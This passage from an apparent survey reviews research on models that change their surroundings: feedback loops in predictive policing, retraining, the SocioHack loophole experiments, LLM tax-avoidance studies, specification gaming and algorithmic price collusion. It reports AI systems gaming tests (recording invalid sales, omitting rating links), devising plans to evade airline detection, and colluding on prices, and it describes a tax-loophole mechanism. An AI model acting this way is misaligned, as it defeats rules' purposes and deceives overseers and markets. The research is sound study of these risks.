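Crimes that residents report help correct the counts, because residents can call the police wherever officers are patrolling, but in the model these reports only reduce the distortion. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of the crimes that officers discover in each neighbourhood, in proportion to how often patrols go there. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the program ignores 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those in B. Two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of balls. In the simulations this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split, although PredPol's predictions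 remained noisy. The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

In the urn model, crime rates never change, but police patrols shift between neighbourhoods, which changes whose offences the police discover. The model leaves out deterrence, though Perdomo and colleagues note that real patrols may also deter crime, which would reduce the number of new records from the neighbourhood with more patrols.

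### Calibrated forecasts and their limits

Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. The 1954 papers proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them on average, but did not show how to find such forecasts. Perdomo gives a method that always works if the outcomes stay within a fixed range and the forecasts affect only outcomes. For example, a prediction of heart disease may change whether a patient becomes ill, but not the patient's age or past smoking. The method works even if the surroundings respond in jumps, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil below a cut-off. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many groups of people at once, a property called multicalibration.

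One algorithm that achieves this keeps a record of its past errors. Before each forecast, it looks for a value at which the errors in similar cases cancel out. If there is no such value, it forecasts 100 percent when past forecasts were too low and 0 percent when they were too high. Each round produces a forecasting rule, and after many rounds the algorithm picks one of these rules at random for each new case. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. The algorithm works without advance information about how people will respond.

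Perdomo then shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. We can illustrate his example with a bank whose depositors read a daily forecast of the chance of a run. The true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower when it is above 50. No forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a tiny fraction more is calibrated, because the true chances of 51 and 49 percent average 50.

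That forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecasting rule can do in this situation. Someone who forecast a zero chance of a run every day would have an average squared error of 0.01, because a run would then happen on 1 percent of days. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to both steer events and match them.

However, a daily forecast of 100 percent also has an average squared error of 0.01, because it causes a run on 99 percent of days. The two forecasts are equally accurate, although the 100 percent forecast ruins the bank and the other keeps it open. A system that steers towards predictable outcomes could produce either result unless somebody specifies which one they want.

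### What retraining favours

The 2020 theorem doesn't cover cases where the surroundings respond strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers such cases, assuming that some part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. For a video, the stable signal might be quality, which holds visitors' attention whether or not the platform promotes the video.

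Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. Engineers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback. In the video example, with a penalty of strength δ (delta), each retraining sets the prediction to the last average divided by 1 + δ. When ε = 1.2, the prediction grew without limit without the penalty. With δ = 1, it goes from 10 to 11, 11.6 and 11.96, and settles at 12.5.

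The penalty stops the runaway but makes the predictions too low, since visitors watch for 25 minutes on average when the prediction is 12.5. The better video still ranks first. If a worse video would hold visitors for 5 minutes without promotion, its prediction settles at 6.25, below the better video's 12.5. Hardt's result is about such rankings. He also proves that a platform can rescale its predictions after every round instead of penalising large ones. If clicks depend 90 percent on a video's position and 10 percent on its quality, he expects repeated retraining to end up ranking by quality.

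The result is less reassuring if some videos gain more from promotion than others. Suppose a third video would hold visitors for only 8 minutes without promotion but has an ε of 1.5. With the same penalty, its prediction settles at 16, above the better video's 12.5. Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback allow for this, and there is little reason to expect real feedback to be even.

His analysis also provides a way to detect a runaway early. In the table above, dividing the second increase by the first gives 2.5/5 = 0.5 in one column and 14.4/12 = 1.2 in the other. These are the values of ε, so the platform could tell after two retrainings whether its predictions were running away. The calculation fails if something else changes at the same time, such as visitors' habits over a holiday.

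Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If 10 percent of each new training set is fresh human text, the model's distance from the human pattern shrinks by a tenth with every round. This assumes that the human text is independent of the model, which is false if people have started to write differently because they use it.

### When people's preferences change too

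In all these results, the data change once people start using the model, but the loss ℓ, the standard for judging the model, stays the same. In the "performative target shift" that Großmann describes, citing 2024 work by Carroll and co-authors, the standard changes too. One of his examples is that regular contact with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency.

A news service might have to choose between recommending mostly sport and mostly politics to a reader. The reader would now give the sports articles 6 out of 10 and the political ones 5. A year of mostly sport would raise the reader's rating for sport to 8, while a year of mostly politics would get the reader absorbed in politics and raise its rating to 9. Sport is the better choice by the reader's present tastes, but politics is better by the tastes each choice would produce. A service that measures satisfaction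 at the end of the year will favour politics, even if nobody at the company intended to change the reader's interests.

More data can't show which standard is right. Defining an optimal model requires a loss function, and here there are at least two, one based on the reader's tastes before the year and one based on their tastes after it. Judging the service by aims set in advance makes the change visible, but it also gives the reader's old tastes priority over the new ones. The reader may disagree with that priority and be glad to have discovered politics.

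### How little intelligence the effect needs

A simple statistical model can change the world it describes if people act on it. The platform's model in the video example is an average, and the policing model is an urn of coloured balls. Neither represents the people it affects, but each can change its surroundings because staff promote a video when the average is high and an officer goes wherever the drawn ball indicates.

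The size of ε depends on how closely people follow the prediction. If the platform's staff follow it half as closely, ε falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the prediction settles at 25 minutes instead of growing without limit. If they ignore it, ε is zero and the prediction stays at 10 minutes. The same program produces all three results, depending on how closely staff follow it. Finding ε for a real lender or police force requires field measurements.

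Replacing the average with a much more capable model would change nothing in this example if the platform trained the model in the same way. The last average is already the best possible answer to the platform's question, so the model would produce the same numbers. This supports the rival explanation that unintended change comes mainly from access and authority.

Capability would matter if the model could learn the distribution map and anticipate how people would respond. It could then misstate the odds to make events easier to predict, as the best forecaster of the biased coin does. People may also trust a capable model more than a crude one and follow it more closely. Greater capability would then increase ε, which is fixed in the mathematics.

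## Experiments: language models trained inside simulated rules

Unlike the video platform's average and the policing urn, which changed their surroundings without understanding them, a language model can read a rule, so it may find a gap in the wording before anyone has acted on it. Liu and colleagues used SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions, to test whether training a model to score well under a rule also teaches it societal hacking.

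Thirty-two of the institutions are historical, meaning that each follows a real regulation as it stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Examples are the American rule on share sales that company insiders plan in advance, and the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues left the amendments out of the simulation and kept them as an answer key.

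Twenty institutions are synthetic. A language model wrote the rules of each around one or two of ten kinds of loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. Human annotators checked that each loophole was possible to find but not obvious. Another twenty institutions are fictional, with the same rules and loopholes as the synthetic ones but in invented settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance.

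The main model in the experiment was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Its prompt contained the regulation, the role it had to play and a table of points for different outcomes. The prompt included an instruction to aim for a high score but didn't mention loopholes. The model replied with a plan in ordinary prose. It had no access to the list of actions the simulator recognised or the rules that determined each action's outcome.

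Another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, plays the institution. It identifies which listed actions a plan involves, applies the hidden rules to find the consequences, and adds up the points. When a plan exploits a gap, Gemini also writes a patch, a new rule to close it, which appears in the prompt for the next round. Each institution gets ten rounds of six plans.

### The reward rule

A plan that breaks a patch earns 0, as does one that is badly formed. Any other plan earns a base of 0.5, or of 1 if it beats the best score from earlier rounds. It also earns a rank score between 0 and 1, which depends on how it compares with the other valid plans in its round. Suppose the best score so far is 100 points and the rank scores are evenly spaced:

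| Plan | Points | Base | Rank score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 120 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| C | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| E | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| F (breaks a patch) | 200 | 0 | none | 0 | −1 |

Training makes plans like A and B more likely and plans like D, E and F less likely. An honest plan and a loophole worth 140 points each would earn the same reward, so the model learns to use loopholes only where they score higher than honest work. The patches stop it from using the same loophole for ten rounds.

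### What the trained model found

To count successes, Gemini compares each plan with the real amendments and decides whether the plan exploits a gap that one of them closed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matches. Precision is the share of plans that match an amendment.

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that also produce sixty plans but without changing the model's parameters. Repeated sampling generates all sixty at once, with no patches. Iterated prompting adds patches after every round, as training does. Evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring plans and uses a language model to combine and alter them.

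| Method | Historical recall (%) | Historical precision (%) | Synthetic recall (%) | Fictional recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the historical institutions, training had the best recall and precision. If each institution has ten amendments, as the airline one described below does, training found 196 of 320 and repeated sampling found 172. About 13 percent of the trained model's distinct plans matched no amendment. Liu and colleagues count these plans as novel, but some may be bad ideas.

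Four other open-weight models reached recall of 46 to 52 percent on the historical set after the same training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion, so size made little difference in that range. All four had lower recall after training than the main model had without it.

Liu and colleagues then tried to stop the behaviour by multiplying the penalties in the points table by factors from 0 to 20. The deduction for a suspended social media account, for example, could rise from 100 points to 2,000. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed recall. The reward rule may explain part of this, because it uses only the order of the scores and whether a plan sets a new record. A penalty twenty times as large has no effect unless it changes one of those.

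They also tried several changes to the training itself on three of the historical institutions. The most effective change, making the model's choice of words less random, lowered recall from 70 percent to 57 percent.

When asked to review the loopholes it had found, the model flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative. It did well on plans that contained obvious legal or ethical language but badly on those that exploited an ambiguous procedure. Its refusals also depended on the prompt's wording. It often refused when told to "hack this system and find a loophole" but almost never when asked for a high score. The same pattern appeared with repeated sampling as well as with training, so training didn't cause it.

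Patches didn't end the search for loopholes either. In five institutions, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 and found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Many patches banned a plan's wording but not its mechanism, and later plans used the same mechanism in more compliant language. Liu and colleagues conclude that loopholes and patches keep prompting each other without reaching a stable state. However, scores mostly peaked early and then fell, so the patches did make loopholes less rewarding.

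### The airline ticket

One experiment simulates historical rules for airline tickets. The traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination.

Suppose a direct flight from Boston to Chicago costs $300, but a ticket from Boston to Omaha with a change in Chicago costs $180. Someone who wants to go to Chicago can buy the Omaha ticket and leave the airport in Chicago. Travellers call this hidden-city ticketing. Doing this would save $120 and earn 170 points.

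The trained model's plan combines hidden-city ticketing with several other tactics. The traveller books seven to sixteen weeks ahead in the browser's private mode and compares fuel surcharges. The traveller also takes only hand luggage, because a checked bag would go on to Omaha, and doesn't link a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Liu and colleagues interpret this last precaution as a way to evade airline software that detects skipped flights. If so, the traveller is trying to hide skipping the flight from the airline, and it is hard to describe that as staying formally within the rules.

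Gemini matched this one plan to nine of the ten amendments, which seems generous. Three of the amendments concern cancelled return flights, visa checks and back-to-back tickets (overlapping round trips that people buy to get a lower fare), none of which the plan mentions. Since only one amendment went unmatched, Gemini must have credited the plan with at least two of these three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may give too much credit to broad strategies. A paragraph that lists many tricks can therefore greatly raise recall. Across the historical institutions, the first plan found during training matched 44 percent of the amendments on average.

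The case also shows that whether an outcome is unintended depends on whose intentions count. The plan defeats the airline's purpose, but the traveller asked for a cheap trip and would get one. A change in the surroundings would be unintended only if it went beyond the traveller's request, for example if so many people used the trick that airlines stopped selling cheap connecting tickets.

### Discovery or memory

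Liu and colleagues took their historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents. Language models train on the same kinds of text, so deleting an amendment from the simulation doesn't remove what the model has already learned about it. Hidden-city ticketing, for instance, is well known to travellers. Repeated sampling reached 53.75 percent without further training, and some of that could come from loopholes the model had already seen in its training text.

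The same doubt applies to one of their most striking observations. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the trained model first found a gap that Congress closed in 2003, when it limited drug companies to a single 30-month delay for each application to sell a generic version. It then found that drug companies could pay generic rivals to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Its later plans led to patches that resemble bills Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model retracing the history of reform and then going beyond it. But lawyers and journalists had written about all these reforms, including the proposed ones, before the model was trained, and the oldest reforms have had the most time to be written about.

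The fictional institutions were meant to show whether the model could discover loopholes rather than remember them, because nobody has written news stories about loopholes in an invented world. Repeated sampling from the untrained model found 60.60 percent of the loopholes there, a higher share than in the historical set. The model can therefore find at least some loopholes by reading the rules, without having seen them before. With training, it found only 52.10 percent of the fictional loopholes, and on the synthetic set evolutionary search did slightly better than training.

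Training looks better in one result, where a model trained only on historical institutions did better on the synthetic and fictional ones than a model trained directly on those. Its best saved version was more than 15 points ahead on both sets, which would also put it ahead of repeated sampling. The model seems to have learned a general skill, although picking the best of several versions makes its lead look larger.

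Chance also affects the results. For the rule on insiders' share sales, recall was 30, 60, 30, 40 and 50 percent at five increasing randomness settings, which looks like noise. Averaging over 32 institutions should remove most of it, so training probably does outperform repeated sampling on the historical set, but only slightly. Jack Clark, in issue 460 of his AI newsletter *Import AI*, calls the high scores "totally unsurprising" because he regards the tasks as tests of capability "with some dash of grey morality layered on top".

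### A language model as the institution

Because Gemini plays the institution, the trained model might be exploiting Gemini's habits instead of the rules. Liu and colleagues ran three checks. In a sample of 100 comparisons between a plan and an amendment, Gemini agreed with human annotators on 93. In a separate sample, annotators accepted Gemini's reading of a plan's actions in about 90 percent of their individual verdicts, including those on plans in which Gemini had found no listed action. When Gemini had found at least one, both annotators accepted its reading in 74 percent of cases.

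For the third check, Liu and colleagues showed two plans to the model they were training and asked which one Gemini would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and they take this as evidence that it had not simply learned Gemini's preferences. The inference is weak, because a system can exploit something it can't describe, as Layzell's evolved circuits did when they picked up radio signals without any model of radio.

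These checks also cannot show that the simulated consequences resemble real ones. Annotators can confirm that a plan involves skipping a flight, but whether a real airline would notice depends on facts that the simulation's builders had to supply.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit using coded rules instead of a language model as the institution. Each side chooses from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities. One player was a small neural network whose only input was 13 numbers describing the case. After 300 practice games against a hand-written strategy, it won 74 percent of its games, counting a settlement as half a win. GPT-4o, a large language model given instructions but no training on the game, won 43 percent.

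This result is probably weaker support for the rival explanation than it seems, even though the small network can't read law. When every player faced every other, the network had an advantage only over the hand-written strategy, and GPT-4o did better. The network had probably learned the weaknesses of its practice opponent.

Badhe reports that players raised their opponents' costs with series of document requests, each valid under the rules. This probably doesn't count as unintended, because the network's reward included points for increasing the burden on the other side. Badhe's measure of exploitation also flagged more than 95 percent of games for all four kinds of player, including the hand-written strategy, so it can't show that learning produced the tactics.

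### Asking directly for loopholes

Other researchers have asked models directly for gaps in the law. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public register of suspect transactions. An expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each one. The researchers gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax lawyer graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that would work in law and in practice, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7.

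The models failed on more than two-thirds of the cases, even though the sources were public and probably in their training data. Blair-Stanek and colleagues infer that the models had memorised little, perhaps because the tax authority leaves out the details that would let readers copy a scheme. SocioHack's judge doesn't require such details, since a plan matches an amendment if it targets the same weakness.

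One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since the team searched court decisions and tax documents and found no earlier description of it. It uses a fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. If the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund when it sells the losing bet at a loss of $100, the taxpayer can claim $90 of that loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer owns only 10 percent. When the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, the taxpayer has to report only $10 of the $100 gain. The taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to set against other income, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing. The strategy is better evidence of discovery than any historical match in SocioHack, but it is a single case, and the model had been asked for a tax strategy.

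The tax study also gives a reason to be careful about using language models as judges. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked newer models whether the broken versions were at least arguable. Claude 4 accepted 20 of them, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, while a tax expert would have accepted none. The same models' grades for complete strategies agreed only moderately with the lawyer's. The judge in SocioHack has the easier task of deciding whether a plan and an amendment concern the same gap. Human checks suggest that Gemini usually does this well, but a plan that concerns a real gap can still fail in court.

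*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) reports much lower scores. It tested whether models could find hidden legal flaws that disrupt a government as soon as somebody notices them. In Australia in 2017, for example, politicians discovered that a constitutional ban on dual citizens in parliament applied to the deputy prime minister, among others. Lawyers altered real statutes so that an important provision no longer worked but the text still looked normal. Six models received the original and the altered law and had to explain the problem. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The others scored between 2 and 7 percent.

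Memory can't fully explain the gap between 10 percent here and 61 percent in SocioHack, because models also did well on SocioHack's invented worlds. The tasks differ in other ways. SocioHack gives a model sixty attempts, a table of points showing what to aim for, and credit for any plan that touches the right weakness. Sadler and Sherburn accept only one answer, and finding it may require following a definition through several sections of an act. All six models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

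Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, used a language model only to translate ordinary sentences into code. They worked from about a dozen provisions of tax and company law written as formal rules, and a search program tried different ways for an American company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent to them. Every complete arrangement earned the same revenue before tax, so large differences in profit pointed to a loophole. The most profitable group of arrangements relied on two Dutch provisions about three times per arrangement, compared with less than once in the other groups.

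A second program looked for the structure behind the profitable plans and recovered the "Double Irish with Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020. In it, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the companies that make the sales.

The search program worked without any understanding of tax. It needed only a set of possible moves and a way to calculate the profit from each, which again favours the rival explanation. But people had already done the difficult part, which was to choose the few laws that make the scheme possible and express them in a form a computer could search. The language models that Fratrič and colleagues tried did this poorly. Capability matters here because a language model that can work directly from the text of a law makes much of this preparation unnecessary.

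### The same access with more training

SocioHack gave its models no tools and didn't include the most advanced commercial systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) partly fills this gap with eight small tests, some of which give the model tools. In one, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that a colleague made. In another, the researchers check whether a customer-service model is more likely to leave out the link for rating its work when the customer is angry.

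Every commercial model tested, including 2025 versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, gamed most of the tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. Giving a model a way to abandon the task, or telling it not to use a particular trick, made gaming much less common but didn't end it.

They also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, one model was made by training the other further, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The further-trained models gamed the tests 32 to 170 percent more often. Since both models in a pair had the same tests and tools, this is close to a fair test of the view that access alone explains the gaming, and the result counts against it.

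The study doesn't show whether the further-trained models were more willing to cheat or just better able to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models never got far enough in the more complicated tests to cheat. Cheating increased by an average of about 300 percent in the coding tests but 43 percent in the others, which are more like office work. Recording a colleague's sale breaks the rules outright, so it is reward hacking but not societal hacking.

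### From simulated rules to real ones

In SocioHack's simulations, five different models received points for good results under a written rule. All five produced plans that defeated the rule's purpose, although nobody had asked for loopholes, and their usual refusals didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. They suggest that regulators could use the same method to test draft rules, with experts checking what it finds.

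The simulation can't show how often such plans would succeed in reality. A plan earns points only through actions on a list that the simulation's builders wrote. Bird and Layzell's objection to simulating new sensors also applies here, because a loophole that depends on something missing from the list can't score, however well it would work outside the simulation. A plan can also score well in the simulation but fail immediately in a real office because a clerk finds it suspicious.

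SocioHack's simulator also treats every valid plan as authorised and carried out. In reality, an accountant might refuse to sign, or a traveller might decide that the trick is too much trouble. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many real tax strategies are arguable enough to avoid penalties but would lose in court, so taxpayers who use them rely on not being audited. Whether such a strategy saves money therefore depends on how often the tax office audits returns, as well as on the text of the law.

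In each attempt, the model in SocioHack turns one prompt into one plan and stops, as a simple processor does, so it is not yet an embedded AI system in the full sense. The feedback loop runs through the researchers' software, which scores the plan, adjusts the model and adds the patch. None of these studies created the slower loop that Liu and colleagues warn about, which runs through a real institution.

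Clark expects automated systems to subject public bodies to a kind of "institutional DDoS", by analogy with attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests. A system would need to write its plans and also submit more of them than an office could handle. None of the models in these experiments could submit anything to a real office, so we can't infer from the results how likely such a flood is. That depends largely on which offices accept filings from software and whether a person reads them.

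## Experiments on markets, online feedback and groups of agents

In SocioHack, the researchers' software determined how the simulated institution responded to each plan. In a market, much of the response comes from competitors. If a shop cuts its prices, a nearby shop may do the same, and the first shop must then set its next price in a market it has helped to change. Economists have studied how learning programs behave in this position by letting them compete in simulated markets.

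### How two pricing programs come to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms with similar products. Suppose each product costs $1 to make. If each firm set its best price given the other's, both would charge about $1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

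A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. It keeps a table that estimates how much profit will follow from charging a particular price after a particular pair of prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. These random choices become rarer over time. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

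new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α (alpha) sets the weight given to new experience, and δ (delta) sets the weight given to later profits. The programs start with no information about demand, can't exchange messages and aren't instructed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues tried thousands of combinations of settings. On average, the firms earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. The effect was smaller with three or four firms, but still substantial.

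The risk of retaliation can explain why neither firm undercuts the other. With 100 potential customers per period, the demand formula gives each firm a profit of $33.75 when both charge the monopoly price of $1.92, and $22.30 when both charge the competitive price of $1.47. A firm that drops to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns about $41.20, a gain of roughly $7.50. But if the rival retaliates and both charge $1.47 in the next period, the firm earns about $11.50 less than it would have at the old prices, so one period of retaliation outweighs the gain.

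To see whether the programs had learned to retaliate, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment. They don't count high prices as collusion without it, because high prices might only mean that the programs have failed to find more profitable ones. They also made the programs short-sighted by lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35. The profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points.

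The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than a year and a half if prices change every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, though.

### Whether punishment keeps the prices high

Later simulations have mostly confirmed the high prices. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), none of 500 runs with the original settings ended at competitive profits. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) let demand vary and found that far-sighted programs still earned 65 to 90 percent of the maximum collusive profit.

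The explanation has held up less well. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning and examined the strategies. They found the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their old prices or cycle of prices. But in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*, when there was nothing to punish.

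In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of how the programs respond to cheating, since they would have returned after any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to depart from each rival's strategy. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best departure raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent. On this account, prices stay high because the programs never try these more profitable strategies. A rival that could plan several periods ahead might use them.

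The 17.5 percent gain is hard to reconcile with one of the original findings. In a representative experiment, Calvano and colleagues found that both firms were playing their best response in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures. They trained their programs somewhat differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, and repeated their tests on only five pairs trained by the original method. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than the programs' odd response to price increases.

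The two teams agree that the coordination is specific to each pair of programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, with learning still off, their index of how far prices exceed the competitive level fell by 80 percent. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, with learning on, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then partly recovered.

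Studies disagree about what happens when firms use different software. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that collusion depends heavily on both programs having the same settings, and argues that independent firms would be unlikely to choose identical ones. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes instead that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

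Keeping prices high doesn't take much intelligence, whatever the mechanism. A Q-learning program can do it without any concept of a competitor or a customer, but it needs the authority to set prices, a rival that responds, and a great deal of time.

### Language models that set prices

A language model is trained on text about markets before it sets its first price, so it might not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the same simulated market. In each period, a firm's agent received its costs and up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and then chose a price. Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer.

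The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 periods per run. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

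One possible reason is that agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations at earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on a product costing $1. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

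Fish and colleagues also found that the agents tended to follow each other's price changes, a pattern they regard as consistent with reward and punishment, but the response was small. When a competitor's price fell by 10 cents, an agent lowered its next price by about 1 cent with the first prompt and about a fifth of a cent with the second. By that estimate, a firm that dropped from $1.92 to $1.66 for one period would lose less than half of its $7.50 gain to the rival's response. These are averages over ordinary play, and a deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, the agents may have avoided cutting prices to prevent price wars that their rivals would not have started.

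The tendency has persisted through several changes to the experiment. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should weaken any threat of future punishment, but it left prices almost unchanged and made the agents mention price wars more often. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The average price was $1.79, and the firms earned a little under half of the extra profit available to a monopoly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models divided products among themselves in a different market, where firms choose how much of each of several products to sell.

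*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion broke down when the competitors were of different kinds. Two agents running the same DeepSeek model reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. When one faced a Q-learning program instead, sustained collusion did not emerge within 1,000 rounds. In Fish and colleagues' study, prices stayed high when the two agents had different prompts, but both agents used the same model. A market in which most sellers rely on one or two AI companies for pricing may therefore be at greater risk of collusion than the individual sellers realise.

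A capable model shortens the learning from hundreds of thousands of periods to a few hundred. If prices change once a day, learning takes less than a year instead of more than two thousand years. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had done best at the simpler task of pricing for a monopoly, so the effect probably requires a minimum level of competence.

Whether anyone intended the result depends on what the firms wanted beforehand. The owners asked for profit and got it, but they may not have wanted to take part in anything resembling a cartel. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the model's answer was no. The simulated market leaves out new competitors, changing costs and managers who overrule the software, so evidence about real prices must come from other sources, such as a study of German petrol stations.

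### Learners that change their own data

Ordinary retraining gave the biased-coin forecaster no incentive to make the coin more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether other training methods would lead a learner to exploit its influence over its own data.

In one test, a program forecasts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The high forecast increases the error now but makes the next round easier. Krueger and colleagues wanted the program to ignore this opportunity.

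With ordinary training, it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often began to forecast above 0.5. A copy that happened to make high forecasts had an easier task, so it scored better and was duplicated more often. No copy had to work out why high forecasts helped. Layzell's circuits became radio receivers in much the same way.

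A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. With population-based training and a large population, agents often cooperated instead.

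Even a Q-learning program without any population sometimes failed. It stored only two estimates, one for each move, and couldn't see its previous move. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. This made its estimate for cooperating too high. In effect, the program gave up immediate reward for higher rewards later, which its designers had tried to prevent.

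Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

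The simulation was designed so that the service influences its readers, so the experiment can't show how strong that influence is on real readers. It does show that a developer can increase the influence by changing the training method without changing the target. A company could do this without special software. For example, if it tries twenty recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may select the one that drove away the readers who were hardest to please.

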